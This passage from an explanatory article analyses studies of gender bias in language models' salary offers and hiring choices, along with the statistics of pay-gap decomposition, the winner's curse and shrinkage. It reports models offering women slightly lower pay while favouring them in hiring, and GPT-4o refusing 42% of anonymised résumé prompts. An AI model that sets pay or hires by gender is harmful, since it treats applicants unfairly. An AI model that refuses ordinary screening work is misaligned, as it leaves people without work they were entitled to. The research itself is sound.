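The test doesn't show which gender was offered more, so readers have to rely on the chart and the pay ratios for that. The test can also pick up differences in how widely the offers vary. The largest gap isn't always between women and men. In Llama 2 7B, the difference between "he/him" and "they/them" candidates was about 14.6 points, larger than any difference between women and men in the table.

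If the offers for one résumé roughly follow a bell curve, a D of 12 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10% of pay, that shift is 3 cents on the dollar. The real spread may be larger or smaller, but even the clearest differences in the table are compatible with quite small pay gaps.

The paper's pay ratios are consistent with this. The lowest, 89 cents, was for Mistral in consulting, with pronouns and the diversity statement. That is 5 cents above the 84 cents with which Gerszberg and colleagues compare their results. The average over all industries was above 97 cents.

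### Preferred for the job, offered less

Gerszberg and colleagues report that most of their models favored women as candidates but offered them lower pay. However, the paper's appendix suggests that few individual models clearly did both.

With pronouns and the plain prompt, only Gemini and GPT-4 rated women's and men's qualifications significantly differently, and they were the only two models whose pay offers did not differ significantly. With gendered names, Gemini and Llama 2 7B gave significantly different ratings, but of these two, only Llama 2 7B also offered significantly different pay.

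The results for hiring decisions also varied between models. With gendered names, hiring decisions differed significantly in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, but pay did not differ significantly in either. With pronouns, hiring decisions differed in Gemini and the two larger Llama models, and pay also differed significantly in those two Llama models. The hiring test for pronouns included "they/them" candidates, so the difference may not be between women and men. "Preferred but offered less" therefore describes the models as a group better than it describes any one of them.

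Other studies also support the hiring half of the finding. In the largest test, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) had 22 models choose between a woman and a man for jobs in 70 professions. Each prompt contained a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name. The model then saw the same pair with the names swapped, so the women and men had the same qualifications overall. In 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. The preference for women was statistically significant for every model and for every profession except carpenters.

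To check whether the names caused this, Rozado replaced them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". When each label was given to the woman and the man equally often, the models chose women and men at equal rates. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender, by contrast, raised the women's share to 58.9%.

The order of the résumés affected the models' choices more than gender did. The models chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. Combined with the 56.9% rate at which they chose women overall, this implies that they chose a woman about 70% of the time when she came first and about 43% when she came second. A company that always listed candidates alphabetically could give those whose names come early in the alphabet a larger advantage than the models give women.

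Rozado also had the models rate each résumé separately on a scale from 1 to 10, which is closer to what the MIT researchers did. The women's ratings averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the difference was not significant for any single model. When a model must choose between two nearly equal candidates, even a tiny preference can decide the choice. The MIT ratings also concern one candidate at a time, which may be why they differ so little in most models.

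Language models wrote Rozado's résumés and job descriptions, and the two candidates were always closely matched. Real applicants differ more, so gender might decide fewer cases. The preference for women was stronger in occupations with a larger share of women (r = 0.48), but it was also present in male-dominated occupations.

The preference also appears in Japanese. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American-style résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each to five models under 12 pairs of male and female Japanese names, with prompts in Japanese. On a 10-point scale, résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The difference was significant in four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not in Llama 3.3 70B. It was slightly larger for secretaries than for nurses, although women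 dominate both jobs.

Neither Rozado nor Hoffstedde and colleagues asked models for a salary figure, so their results are not evidence about pay. They do make it more likely that the MIT models' preference for women was real.

Hoffstedde and colleagues mention one proposed explanation for why models favor women in hiring. Developers train models on human feedback, partly to stop them from repeating prejudice in their training text, and this may overcorrect. Such training could plausibly change hiring decisions more than salaries, which might explain why a model would favor women for a job and still offer them less. A person who reads a model's refusal to hire a well-qualified woman may recognize it as sexist, but someone who sees only an offer of $92,000 can't tell that a man would have received $95,000. Salary offers could therefore still reflect any association between women and lower pay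 that the model learned from its training text. None of these experiments tests this explanation, though, and Rozado leaves open whether the hiring preference comes from the original training text or from later training.

Gerszberg's earlier thesis abstract describes the biases as originating in the models' training data, while the abstract of the 2026 paper calls them societal biases. The paper's more cautious wording suits the experiment better, since changing the name on a résumé can reveal a bias but not its source.

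### Asking for reasons or fairness

In the MIT experiment, asking the models for reasons, or for fairness through a diversity statement, did not reliably reduce the gap between the salaries they offered men and women. The table shows a fairly steady decline for Llama 2 70B, from 12.0 points with the plain prompt to 8.9 with both additions. But the diversity statement raised the gap for Llama 2 7B from 10.6 to 11.6 points, and the two additions together raised it for GPT-3.5 from 5.3 to 7.7.

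The request for reasons and the diversity statement each increased Mistral's difference, to 4.7 and 5.5 points, but using both reduced it to 1.9, about what chance would produce. With gendered names, the request for reasons raised GPT-3.5's difference from 3.4 to 5.8 points, and the diversity statement lowered it to 1.4. An employer could not have predicted the effect of either addition from its effect on another model or with another set of names.

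The diversity statement had a clearer effect on hiring than on pay. With gendered names, the number of models with significantly different hiring decisions for women and men rose from two of six to five of six. In GPT-3.5, the p-value fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The test doesn't show which gender was favored, but a request to consider diversity presumably made the models more likely to hire women. It didn't raise women's pay to a comparable extent.

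Instructions to ignore gender seem to work little better. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name, not to guess gender from it, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The advantage for women shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but grew in Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers found no meaningful reduction overall.

Removing the name worked far better and eliminated nearly all of the difference, since the résumés contained few other signs of gender. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to answer 42% of the prompts when a placeholder for a private person replaced the name. Removing names would probably narrow a pay gap as well, but real résumés may still reveal gender by mentioning a women's college, a sorority or maternity leave.

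### How far to trust the numbers

The pay results come from models that few people would now choose. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by the time Keita and colleagues ran their last experiment. GPT-4 and Gemini had the smallest differences, but better models have not eliminated the problem, since Born and colleagues found that much newer models still advise men to ask for more than women.

The 89-cent figure is the least reliable of the paper's pay figures. It comes from five consulting résumés and 125 offers for each gender. It is also the lowest ratio among more than 1,200 combinations of model, prompt, set of names and field, so chance probably made it lower than the model's usual ratio in consulting. The paper doesn't give a full list of ratios by field, which would show whether consulting stands out or several other fields have ratios nearly as low.

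The average gap of under 3 cents is based on far more answers, but the paper doesn't make clear how the researchers calculated it, which matters when the figure is this small. Suppose a model offers women $190,000 and men $200,000 in one field, and offers both $50,000 in another. Women get 95 cents on the dollar in the first field and 100 cents in the second, which average 97.5 cents, a gap of 2.5 cents. Adding up the dollars first gives $240,000 for women and $250,000 for men, a ratio of 96 cents and a gap of 4 cents.

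The poster by Gerszberg and colleagues bases its measure of bias on p-values, which it wrongly describes as the probability that two samples come from the same distribution. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distributions are the same. It also depends on the number of answers, so if a model gave ten times as many offers with the same pay gap, its p-value would be far smaller and it would look more biased. The researchers collected about the same number of answers from each model, so comparisons between models aren't badly distorted, but "more bias" in their charts of prompt effects means stronger evidence of a difference, not a larger pay gap.

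The tests also treat the 3,000 offers for each gender as independent, although they come from only 25 names. A model may offer Brianna less than Elizabeth because of the race or class it associates with their names. The test for gendered names treats such differences as if they came from thousands of separate women, so it understates the uncertainty. This is much less of a problem for the pronoun results, which show the clearest differences, because the same 25 names appear with every pronoun.

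The paper's list of model versions gives the 13-billion-parameter file for both Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. This is most likely a copying mistake, because if the researchers had run the same model twice, the results would be very unlikely to differ as much as they did. With pronouns and the plain prompt, the difference in pay was 12.0 points for the model labeled 70B and 3.6 for the one labeled 13B. With gendered names, it was 8.4 and 3.1. Still, the results for the largest Llama model deserve a little less confidence until someone repeats them.

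## Why the gap changes with the level of averaging

Gerszberg and colleagues found a gap of 11 cents on the dollar for one model in one field, but an average gap of under 3 cents across all fields. The gap in human pay often grows when occupations are combined. Women could earn 95 cents on the dollar in every occupation and still earn less than 70 cents overall. The human and model gaps change differently because women and men in the real workforce do different jobs, while in the experiment they have the same résumés.

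### Gaps within occupations and sorting between them

Economists separate these two sources of a pay gap with a technique called decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published an early version in 1955 for rates such as death rates. One population can have a higher death rate than another because its people die more often at each age or because more of them are old, and Kitagawa's method measures how much each contributes. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version for wages that uses regressions, so it can account for schooling, experience and other characteristics at once. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca–Blinder method. The conventional estimates of 17% and 14% that Bach and colleagues found unrepresentative came from an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

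With occupation as the only characteristic, the formula is

M − W = Σ wⱼ(Mⱼ − Wⱼ) + Σ (mⱼ − wⱼ)Mⱼ

M and W are the average pay of all men and of all women, and Mⱼ and Wⱼ are the averages for men and women in occupation j. The share of all men who work in occupation j is mⱼ, the share of all women who work there is wⱼ, and Σ is the sum over all occupations.

If women kept their occupations but received men's pay in each, they would earn Σ wⱼMⱼ on average. The first sum in the formula is this amount minus women's actual average pay, so it measures the gaps within occupations, weighted by where women work. The second sum is men's average pay minus this amount. It measures sorting, and it is positive when men are more concentrated than women in the occupations that pay men well.

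Take a workforce with two occupations and pay in thousands of dollars:

| | Men's pay | Women's pay | Pay ratio | Share of men | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | 100 | 95 | 95 cents | 80% | 30% |
| Carers | 50 | 47.5 | 95 cents | 20% | 70% |
| Everyone | 90 | 61.75 | 69 cents | 100% | 100% |

Men average 90 and women 61.75, a difference of 28.25. If women received men's pay in their present occupations, they would average 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. The pay gaps within occupations therefore account for 65 − 61.75 = 3.25 of the difference, and the sorting of men and women into different occupations accounts for the other 90 − 65 = 25. Equal pay within both occupations would raise women's average pay only from 69 to 72 cents for each dollar men receive.

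The split depends a little on the reference group. Weighting the occupational gaps by men's shares instead, and valuing the differences in shares at women's pay, gives parts of 4.50 and 23.75. Kitagawa's own formula averages the two groups and gives about 3.88 and 24.38. Sorting accounts for most of this gap in every version.

How broadly an occupation is defined can matter more. Suppose engineering consists of two specialties, one paying 110 and the other 90, and each pays women and men the same. If half the male engineers but only a quarter of the female engineers work in the better-paid specialty, men average 100 and women average 95. This 5% gap arises entirely because a smaller share of women work in the better-paid specialty, but a survey that records only "engineer" would count it as a gap within the occupation.

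Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, stress that a decomposition is a form of accounting and may not explain how a gap came about. It also treats existing pay as fixed. If many women moved into engineering, engineers' pay would probably change, so the 25 in the example is not a forecast of the effect of equal shares.

Sorting can also narrow the gap, as it does across the broadest US occupational groups, where the second sum in the formula is negative.

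### What a crossed design leaves out

In a crossed design, mⱼ = wⱼ in every field, so the sorting term is zero. Only the first sum remains:

M − W = Σ wⱼ(Mⱼ − Wⱼ)

This is an average of the gaps in the separate fields, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The pay ratio is also an average of the ratios in each field, with more weight on the fields that pay more:

W/M = Σ (wⱼMⱼ/M) × (Wⱼ/Mⱼ)

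If a model's lowest ratio in any field is 89 cents, its overall ratio can't be lower than that. In the engineers and carers example, by contrast, the ratio is 95 cents in each occupation but 69 cents overall.

The gap falls from 11 cents to under 3 cents with averaging because the measured gaps differ between cells. If every cell had a gap of 11 cents, the average would be 11 cents too. The fall is therefore not evidence that averaging reveals a fairer model. The cells may differ either because the models' gender gap varies by job or because of chance.

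Sorting can return by accident if the women and men in an experiment have different résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models to rate job applications under names that signaled race and gender. In a side test, changing the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, with a raw difference of −0.32. But the applications under Black names in that test were weaker to begin with, averaging 2.96 on a five-point scale against 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to −0.01.

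Missing answers can cause the same problem. If a model gave salaries for some résumés only when they had men's names, the two groups would no longer have the same mix of jobs. When Google's content filter blocked one healthcare résumé for Gemini, Gerszberg and colleagues excluded that résumé under every name, which kept the design balanced.

### Gaps that cancel

Suppose a model's gap is 11 cents in consulting, 1 cent in teaching and −3 cents in nursing, where it offers women more than men. The average gap is (11 + 1 − 3) / 3 = 3 cents, which matches none of the three fields. The higher offers to female nurses lower the average but don't raise the offers to female consultants.

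Experiments with human employers show that a small average gap can conceal larger gaps at individual companies, although they measure callbacks rather than pay. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. On average, the companies contacted women and men at the same rate, 24%. But the gender gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between companies, with some favoring men and others women. Industry explained about half of that variation. Apparel stores tended to favor women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favor men.

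The same thing happens across occupations. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US hiring experiments with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall, but the share of women in an occupation predicted which gender employers favored. In mostly female occupations, White women got more callbacks than White men, while Black women had no such advantage. *Gender Composition Predicts Gender Bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) reanalyzed over 70 experiments from more than 26 countries and also found that being a woman helped more, or hurt less, in occupations with a higher share of women.

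Galos and Coppock note that male-dominated occupations tend to pay better. An average of callbacks gives each callback the same weight whatever the job pays, so women could lose money even if their gains and losses in callbacks balanced exactly. The callbacks they lost would be for better-paid jobs than the ones they gained.

### Why the largest gap is probably too large

Reporting the largest gap avoids cancellation but introduces another error. Every measured gap is the true gap plus some chance variation, so the largest measured gap is likely to be bigger than the true gap in that cell. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it also affects researchers who look for the demographic group with the largest benefit from a treatment.

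Two cells are enough to produce it. Suppose both have a true gap of 3 cents, and chance makes each measurement either 1 or 5 cents with equal probability. The larger of the two measurements is 1 cent a quarter of the time and 5 cents the rest of the time, so it averages 4 cents. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the general result from Jensen's inequality. For unbiased estimates â and b̂ of the true values a and b,

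E[max(â, b̂)] ≥ max(a, b)

where E is the average over many repetitions of the experiment.

The MIT experiment had about 1,248 cells, since it made 52 runs of a model with a prompt and a set of names, each covering 24 fields. Each cell has about 125 offers per gender. To estimate what chance alone could do, assume that a model's offers for the same résumé have a standard deviation of 20% of pay. This figure is an assumption, not a result from the paper. The standard error of the gap in one cell is then

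20% × √(1/125 + 1/125) ≈ 2.5%

The largest of 1,248 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.3 standard errors above the mean. Even if no model treated women and men differently in any field, the largest gap would be about 8% by chance. If every cell had the same true gap of 3%, the largest would be about 11%, close to the gap reported for Mistral in consulting.

So the 11-cent gap could appear even if consulting were no different from the other fields. But the calculation depends heavily on how much offers are assumed to vary. If they vary by 10%, chance contributes about 4 points to the largest gap, and at 30% it contributes about 13. Gerszberg and colleagues must have the real figures, because they needed them to standardize the offers. Publishing them would largely settle how much of the 11 cents chance could explain.

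The winner's curse also affects which model looks most biased. Mistral was the only model with gaps of over 10 cents in any field. That may reflect stronger bias in some fields, but a model whose answers vary more will also produce larger gaps by chance. In the paper's statistical tests, which pool all fields, the gender difference was larger for two of the Llama models than for Mistral.

### Repetition and shrinkage

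The simplest remedy is to collect new offers for the same consulting résumés. The new estimate would be free of the winner's curse, because nobody would have selected it for being large. With 125 new offers per gender, it would still have a standard error of 2.5% under the assumption above. About 800 per gender would reduce that to 1%, and collecting them from a language model would cost little. The result would describe only those five résumés, so a claim about consultants in general would need more.

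Researchers can also correct the existing estimate. In cross-fitting, they use one part of the answers to find the cell with the largest gap and another part to measure that cell's gap, then swap the parts and average the results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were truly similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction that works even when the estimates depend on one another, which would suit the MIT cells because they share résumés and names.

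Shrinkage corrects all the cells at once by moving each measured gap toward the average:

shrunken gap = average + B × (measured gap − average), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the measured gap and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between cells. When s is large compared with τ, B is close to 0 and the estimate moves most of the way to the average. With an average gap of 3 cents, a measured gap of 11 cents and s = 2.5, the estimate is about 4 cents if τ is 1, 6 cents if τ is 2, and 9 cents if τ is 4. Researchers could estimate τ² by taking the variance of all the measured gaps and subtracting the part due to chance, but that requires the full list of gaps by field.

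*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that shrinkage helps most when an estimate is noisy and the true value is near the center, and can hurt when the estimate is already precise or the true value is far from the center. If Mistral's gender gap for consultants really is unusually large, shrinkage will understate it.

Researchers use partial pooling to evaluate language models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) analyzes nine cells from one such evaluation for the effect of cutting text short. Analyzed separately, six cells showed a negligible effect and three were inconclusive. After partial pooling, which pulls noisier estimates more strongly toward the average, all nine showed a negligible effect.

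The results also depend on the value that estimates are shrunk toward. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) graded 97 US employers on how much less often they contacted Black applicants than White ones. The grades explained about 19% of the variation in discrimination between companies when they ignored industry, and 47% when they used it. A similar analysis of the MIT data could shrink Mistral's consulting gap toward a value based on Mistral's gaps in other fields and other models' gaps in consulting, rather than toward a single average across all models and fields.

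### Means, medians and weights

The size of a gap also depends on whether researchers compare means or medians. Models tend to give salaries in round numbers, so when their answers shift, the median may move a lot or not at all. If a model offers women $90,000 in 51% of its answers and $100,000 in the rest, and does the reverse for men, the median gap is $10,000 but the mean gap is only $200. Medians can also match when means differ, as they did in GPT-4 Turbo's salary advice to women and men.

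Human pay clusters at round numbers too. *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (2022) argues that this is partly because firms start with a round number when estimating a worker's pay and refine it only if that is worth the effort. But a national median combines pay from thousands of employers and jobs, so it is less likely to jump by $10,000 than the median of one model's answers about one résumé.

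When the gaps are between medians, the overall gap also may not be an average of the separate gaps. Suppose a model makes three offers per gender for each of two résumés. For the first, it offers men $60,000, $60,000 and $100,000, and women $60,000 each time. For the second, it offers men $100,000 each time, and women $60,000, $100,000 and $100,000. Men and women have the same median offer for each résumé, but when the offers for both résumés are pooled, the median is $100,000 for men and $60,000 for women.

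For the same reason, the decomposition doesn't apply exactly to the official US ratios, which compare medians. Fortin and colleagues explain that regression coefficients for means add up to the overall mean, but those for medians don't add up to the overall median. Suppose that within each occupation in the earlier example, all the men earned the same as each other, and so did all the women. The median man would be an engineer earning 100 and the median woman a carer earning 47.5, so the ratio of medians would be 47.5 cents, compared with 69 cents for means.

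A single extreme answer can also distort a mean. One answer of $1,000,000 instead of $100,000 raises the average of 125 answers by about 7%, enough to create a large gap in one cell. A study that reports both the mean and the median, and says how it treats extreme answers, lets readers see whether a few offers produced the gap.

In a crossed design, averaging the ratios usually gives about the same result as taking the ratio of the averages. The two methods differ far more for human pay, because averaging the ratios leaves out sorting. For the engineers and carers, averaging the ratios gives 95 cents and taking the ratio of the averages gives 69 cents.

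A signed average lets positive and negative gaps cancel, while an absolute average ignores their direction. Gaps of 11, 1 and −3 cents have a signed average of 3 cents and an absolute average of 5 cents. The signed average shows whether a model favors men overall, and the absolute average shows how much gender changes its offers in a typical field.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026), based on nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models, similarly distinguishes "directional bias" from "symmetric instability". With symmetric instability, the model describes the same résumé differently under different names without consistently favoring any group, so a signed average would not show the differences.

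Averaging absolute gaps ignores their direction, so chance differences inflate the average instead of cancelling out. With a standard error of 2.5% and no true gap, the absolute gap would still average about 2%. Researchers therefore need to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Keita and colleagues included a small baseline of repeated identical prompts. This helps because their results for single résumés can go in either direction, even though the male versions have the higher average.

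The remaining choice is how much weight to give each job. In the MIT experiment, aviation and the arts count as much as healthcare and teaching. But about 40 times as many US women work full time in office and administrative support as in construction and extraction. If a study gave these two groups equal weight, each woman in construction would count about 40 times as much as each woman in office support.

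Weighting a model's gaps by the number of women in each occupation would estimate the average effect on working women if all employers followed the model. In the example with gaps of 11, 1 and −3 cents, if 10% of the women were consultants, 50% teachers and 40% nurses, the average would fall from 3 cents to 0.4.

Researchers could also weight women's offers by the jobs women hold and men's offers by the jobs men hold, which would include occupational sorting in the gap again. Suppose a model offered men the salaries in the table of engineers and carers and offered women 97% of those amounts. Women would average 63.05 and men 90, a ratio of 70 cents. A model with no bias would produce 72 cents, and the human employers in the example produce 69. The three ratios are close because they share the same sorting and differ only in how people are paid within each occupation.

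### Comparing like with like

Mistral's 89 cents in consulting and the national 84 cents are averages at different levels. The national figure covers the whole workforce, so it includes the effect of men and women sorting into different fields, which a figure for a single field leaves out.

These comparisons keep the level the same:

| Level | Figure from the model | Human figure to compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
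| One résumé | Offers for the same résumé under women's and men's names | Pay of women and men who match on every recorded characteristic |
| One field | Average gap in that field | Adjusted gap in the same occupation or industry |
| All fields, with the same jobs for women and men | Average over fields, preferably weighted by employment | Average within-occupation gap, or an adjusted gap for the whole workforce |
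| Whole workforce, with the jobs women and men actually hold | Offers weighted by women's and men's actual employment | Raw national gap |
| Whole workforce invented by the model | Average pay of all the invented women and men | Raw gap over the same set of occupations |
| Worst of many fields | Largest gap after repetition or shrinkage | Largest adjusted gap among as many occupations or industries, with the same correction |

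Matching a single field to pay data is harder than it looks from the table. Some of the 24 fields in the MIT experiment are occupations (teacher, chef) and others are industries (aviation, banking). Aviation could include both a pilot and an airline's accountant, so neither a table of pay by occupation nor one by industry fits all the fields.

A single résumé may have no good human match. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, looked for comparable women and men in a survey of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. They found that 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector had no male counterpart who matched them on every recorded characteristic. A standard Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition handles these women by extrapolating from other men. When Strittmatter and Wunsch instead required women and men to match on the most important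 characteristics and used a more flexible method, the unexplained gap shrank by 23% in the private sector and by half in the public sector. An adjusted human gap can therefore change a great deal with the method, even when the list of characteristics stays the same.

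## Other experiments that change only the candidate's gender

The MIT experiment gives a pay ratio for only one field, consulting, so it can't show whether the gaps in models' offers vary across jobs as the real gaps do. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) measured gaps in 28 occupations and compared 16 of them with US survey earnings. The survey gaps averaged 13% of men's pay, while the models' gaps averaged about 1% or less.

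### Salaries for 28 occupations

Nghiem and colleagues used 320 first names, 40 for each gender in each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). They chose names that strongly indicate the group, such as Heather and Tyrone. The names indicate gender less reliably, because they counted a name as female if at least half of the Americans registered with it were female. Some of the names, such as An and Jin, may give a model little information about gender, which would make the measured gap smaller than the gap for clearly gendered names.

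The models were GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, both at temperature 0. In one setting, the prompt contained only the occupation, the name and a statement that the candidate had passed an initial screening. In the other, the prompt also included a short biography. The researchers took 20 real biographies per occupation from the web, half about women and half about men. They had GPT-4o replace each name with a placeholder and each "he" or "she" with "they", then checked all 560 texts by hand. Every biography appeared with all 320 names, so any trace of the original person's gender that survived the editing was the same for female and male names.

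To estimate the gap with biographies, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression for data that come in groups. One accountant's biography might attract about $90,000 under any name and another's $130,000. The regression gives each biography its own baseline and asks how far the offers for female names fall below or above it:

salary = β₀ + β₁ × female + u_b + error

Here "female" is 1 for a female name and 0 for a male one, and u_b is the amount by which biography b raises or lowers every offer. β₁ is the average difference in offers between female and male names, which Nghiem and colleagues divided by the average offer for male names to get a percentage gap. The regression is "mixed" because it combines a fixed effect (β₁), which is the same for all biographies, with random effects (u_b), which differ between them.

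Since every biography appears with the same names, β₁ should equal the plain difference between the two averages. The regression mainly helps with the significance test, because it accounts for the large differences between biographies, which could otherwise hide a small one between women and men. It doesn't account for differences between names, so results reach significance somewhat too easily, as they do for gendered names in the MIT experiment.

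Without biographies, GPT-3.5's offers to women and men differed significantly in four of the 28 occupations. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences. The model offered women more in three of these occupations (attorney, DJ and physician) and less in one (composer). Llama 3 had significant gaps in 12 occupations and offered women less in all of them except poet.

With biographies, the direction was much more consistent, with female names getting lower offers in nearly all of the 26 occupations with significant gaps. The exceptions were rappers in both models, and DJs and fashion models in Llama 3. GPT-3.5 offered rappers with Black female names 7.8% more than those with White male names.

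Among the significant gaps, the average size fell from 3.75% without biographies to 1.17% with them in Llama 3, and from 1.13% to 0.73% in GPT-3.5. This doesn't show that the biographies made the models fairer, because the averages leave out every gap that wasn't significant, and the amount of data affected which gaps were. Without biographies, there were 320 offers per occupation, so only a large gap could be significant. With biographies, there were 6,400, and gaps of half a percent were significant too.

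This problem doesn't affect the 16 occupations that the researchers matched with survey data, because there they averaged all the gaps, significant or not. Adding biographies raised the average gap in those occupations from 0.14% to 0.40% in GPT-3.5 and from 0.42% to 1.01% in Llama 3, so a fuller description of the candidate doesn't reliably reduce the gap.

Adding biographies did narrow the gap in the most extreme case, surgeons in Llama 3. For every dollar the model offered White men, it offered Black women 79 cents when given only names and 95 cents when also given biographies. Averaged over the four racial groups, the gap between female and male surgeons with biographies works out at about 2.6%, more than the 1.8% maximum given in the paper's introduction.

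The same two models preferred women when they had to choose whom to hire. The researchers gave them a list of eight names, one for each combination of gender and group, and told them that the candidates had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 picked female names more than half the time in 23 of the 30 occupations that the researchers could match with labor statistics, and Llama 3 did so in 22. Both models therefore combined a preference for women with lower pay offers, at least when they had a biography to read. Few individual models in the MIT experiment clearly did this.

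### The same occupations in survey data

Nghiem and colleagues took the figures for human workers from the 2022 American Community Survey. Across the 16 occupations with data for both women and men, the average absolute gap was 13.03%. Women earned more than men in three of these occupations, and counting those gaps as negative lowers the average to about 10.9%. Both averages are at least ten times the gap in the models' offers.

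The paper gives its results for single occupations by race as well as gender. The table sets the survey's pay ratios for four occupations beside the models' ratios for White women and White men, with biographies:

| Occupation | US women's pay per dollar of men's, 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chiropractors | 70.3 cents | 99.1 cents | 99.7 cents |
| Accountants | 81.4 cents | 99.2 cents | 95.6 cents |
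| Registered nurses | 91.4 cents | 99.5 cents | 98.4 cents |
| Paralegals | 103.0 cents | 99.6 cents | 99.5 cents |

Chiropractors have the widest gender pay gap of the 16 occupations in the survey, but one of the narrowest in Llama 3's offers. Female paralegals earn slightly more than male ones in the survey, but both models offered them slightly less. Women also earn more than men as dietitians and interior designers in the survey, but neither model offered White women significantly more than White men in either job. The models seem to offer women slightly less in general, with little relation to how much women earn relative to men in the job.

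The paper's own measure of error supports the same conclusion. The models' gaps differed from the survey's by an average of 12.2 to 12.9 percentage points, depending on the model and whether it saw a biography. A model that offered women and men the same salaries would have differed by 13.0 points.

The models did much better on the general level of pay, so a model can evidently learn roughly what an occupation pays without also learning how much less women in it earn. Over 18 occupations, the correlation between the models' median offers and the survey's median earnings was between 0.94 and 0.97. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because the occupations range from personal trainers at $41,000 to surgeons at $344,000, and a model only needs to know roughly which jobs pay well. The average error was 16% to 18% for GPT-3.5 and 18% to 26% for Llama 3. Llama's offers were higher than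 GPT-3.5's. When given biographies, it offered White male accountants an average of $115,056, while the median accountant in the survey earned $80,484.

The survey gaps are based on medians, while the model gaps are based on means. The researchers used means for the models because the models' median offers to women and men were almost identical. Using medians for both would have made the models' gaps look even smaller.

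Two features of the survey data affect the comparison in opposite directions. The 13% gap partly reflects differences in hours, experience and employer, which the models' gaps do not. The survey also reports no earnings above $250,000, so Nghiem and colleagues had to drop physicians and surgeons, and Llama 3's gap for surgeons was well above its average.

The models' offers also vary less than actual earnings when race is included. Of the eight combinations of race and gender in the survey, Asian men earned the most and Hispanic women the least, with a gap equal to 63% of a White man's earnings. In the models' offers, averaged over occupations, that gap never exceeded 5%. Hispanic women always received the lowest or second-lowest offers, but Asian men never received the highest from either model.

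### Twelve versions of each résumé

A name is a weak cue of gender, and real applications contain others. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of their 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial and ethnic groups (the four that Nghiem and colleagues used, plus Arab and Native American). All versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but the female and male versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns and descriptive wording. In one example, the female candidate is Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the male candidate is Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

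All five models assigned the male versions a higher average salary in both recruiter roles. The gaps in the ten combinations of model and role ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average, or from $756 to $2,715. The male average was also higher within every racial group, and it stayed higher under 48 different ways of cleaning and summarizing the answers. (The six groups aren't six independent confirmations, since all of them used the same gendered wording.)

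The average gap is consistent, but results vary a lot between individual résumés. When Keita and colleagues compared male and female versions of the same résumé, keeping race the same, the male version had the higher salary in only 52% to 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. A single applicant could easily be better off with the female version, though women would still lose money overall across thousands of applicants.

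Giving the models the role of a senior expert with fairness training did little to remove the gap. When the models were told to use the entire profile, only GPT-3.5's gap changed significantly between the roles, shrinking by $321. When the researchers instead told the models to predict the salary "based on the name only", while still giving them the whole résumé, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. For Mistral as a regular recruiter, it grew from $2,088 to $4,846. These results may overstate what the models would do without that instruction, because a model told to rely on the name may guess what people with that name earn.

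The paper breaks its results down by race but not by the résumés' 24 occupational categories, so it doesn't show whether the gap is concentrated in a few fields or reversed in others. With roughly 100 résumés per category and twelve versions of each, there should be enough data to check.

### Separating names from wording

The gap of 1% to 3% is the combined effect of several cues. The models might have assigned Ryan Allen a higher salary because he is a man, or because technical leads tend to earn more than people managers.

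To separate the two, Keita and colleagues drew 300 of the résumés at random and made four versions of each, for White and Black candidates. Two were the original female and male versions. The other two were crossed, with a male name, honorific and pronouns on top of female-coded wording, or the reverse. Write S_MF for the salary with a male name and female-coded wording, and so on for the other three. Then

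name effect = ½[(S_MM − S_FM) + (S_MF − S_FF)]

wording effect = ½[(S_MM − S_MF) + (S_FM − S_FF)]

The name effect is the average gain from switching to a male name, honorific and pronouns while the wording stays fixed. The wording effect is the average gain from switching to male-coded wording while the name stays fixed. The two effects add up to S_MM − S_FF, the gap between the original male and female versions, so together they account for the whole gap.

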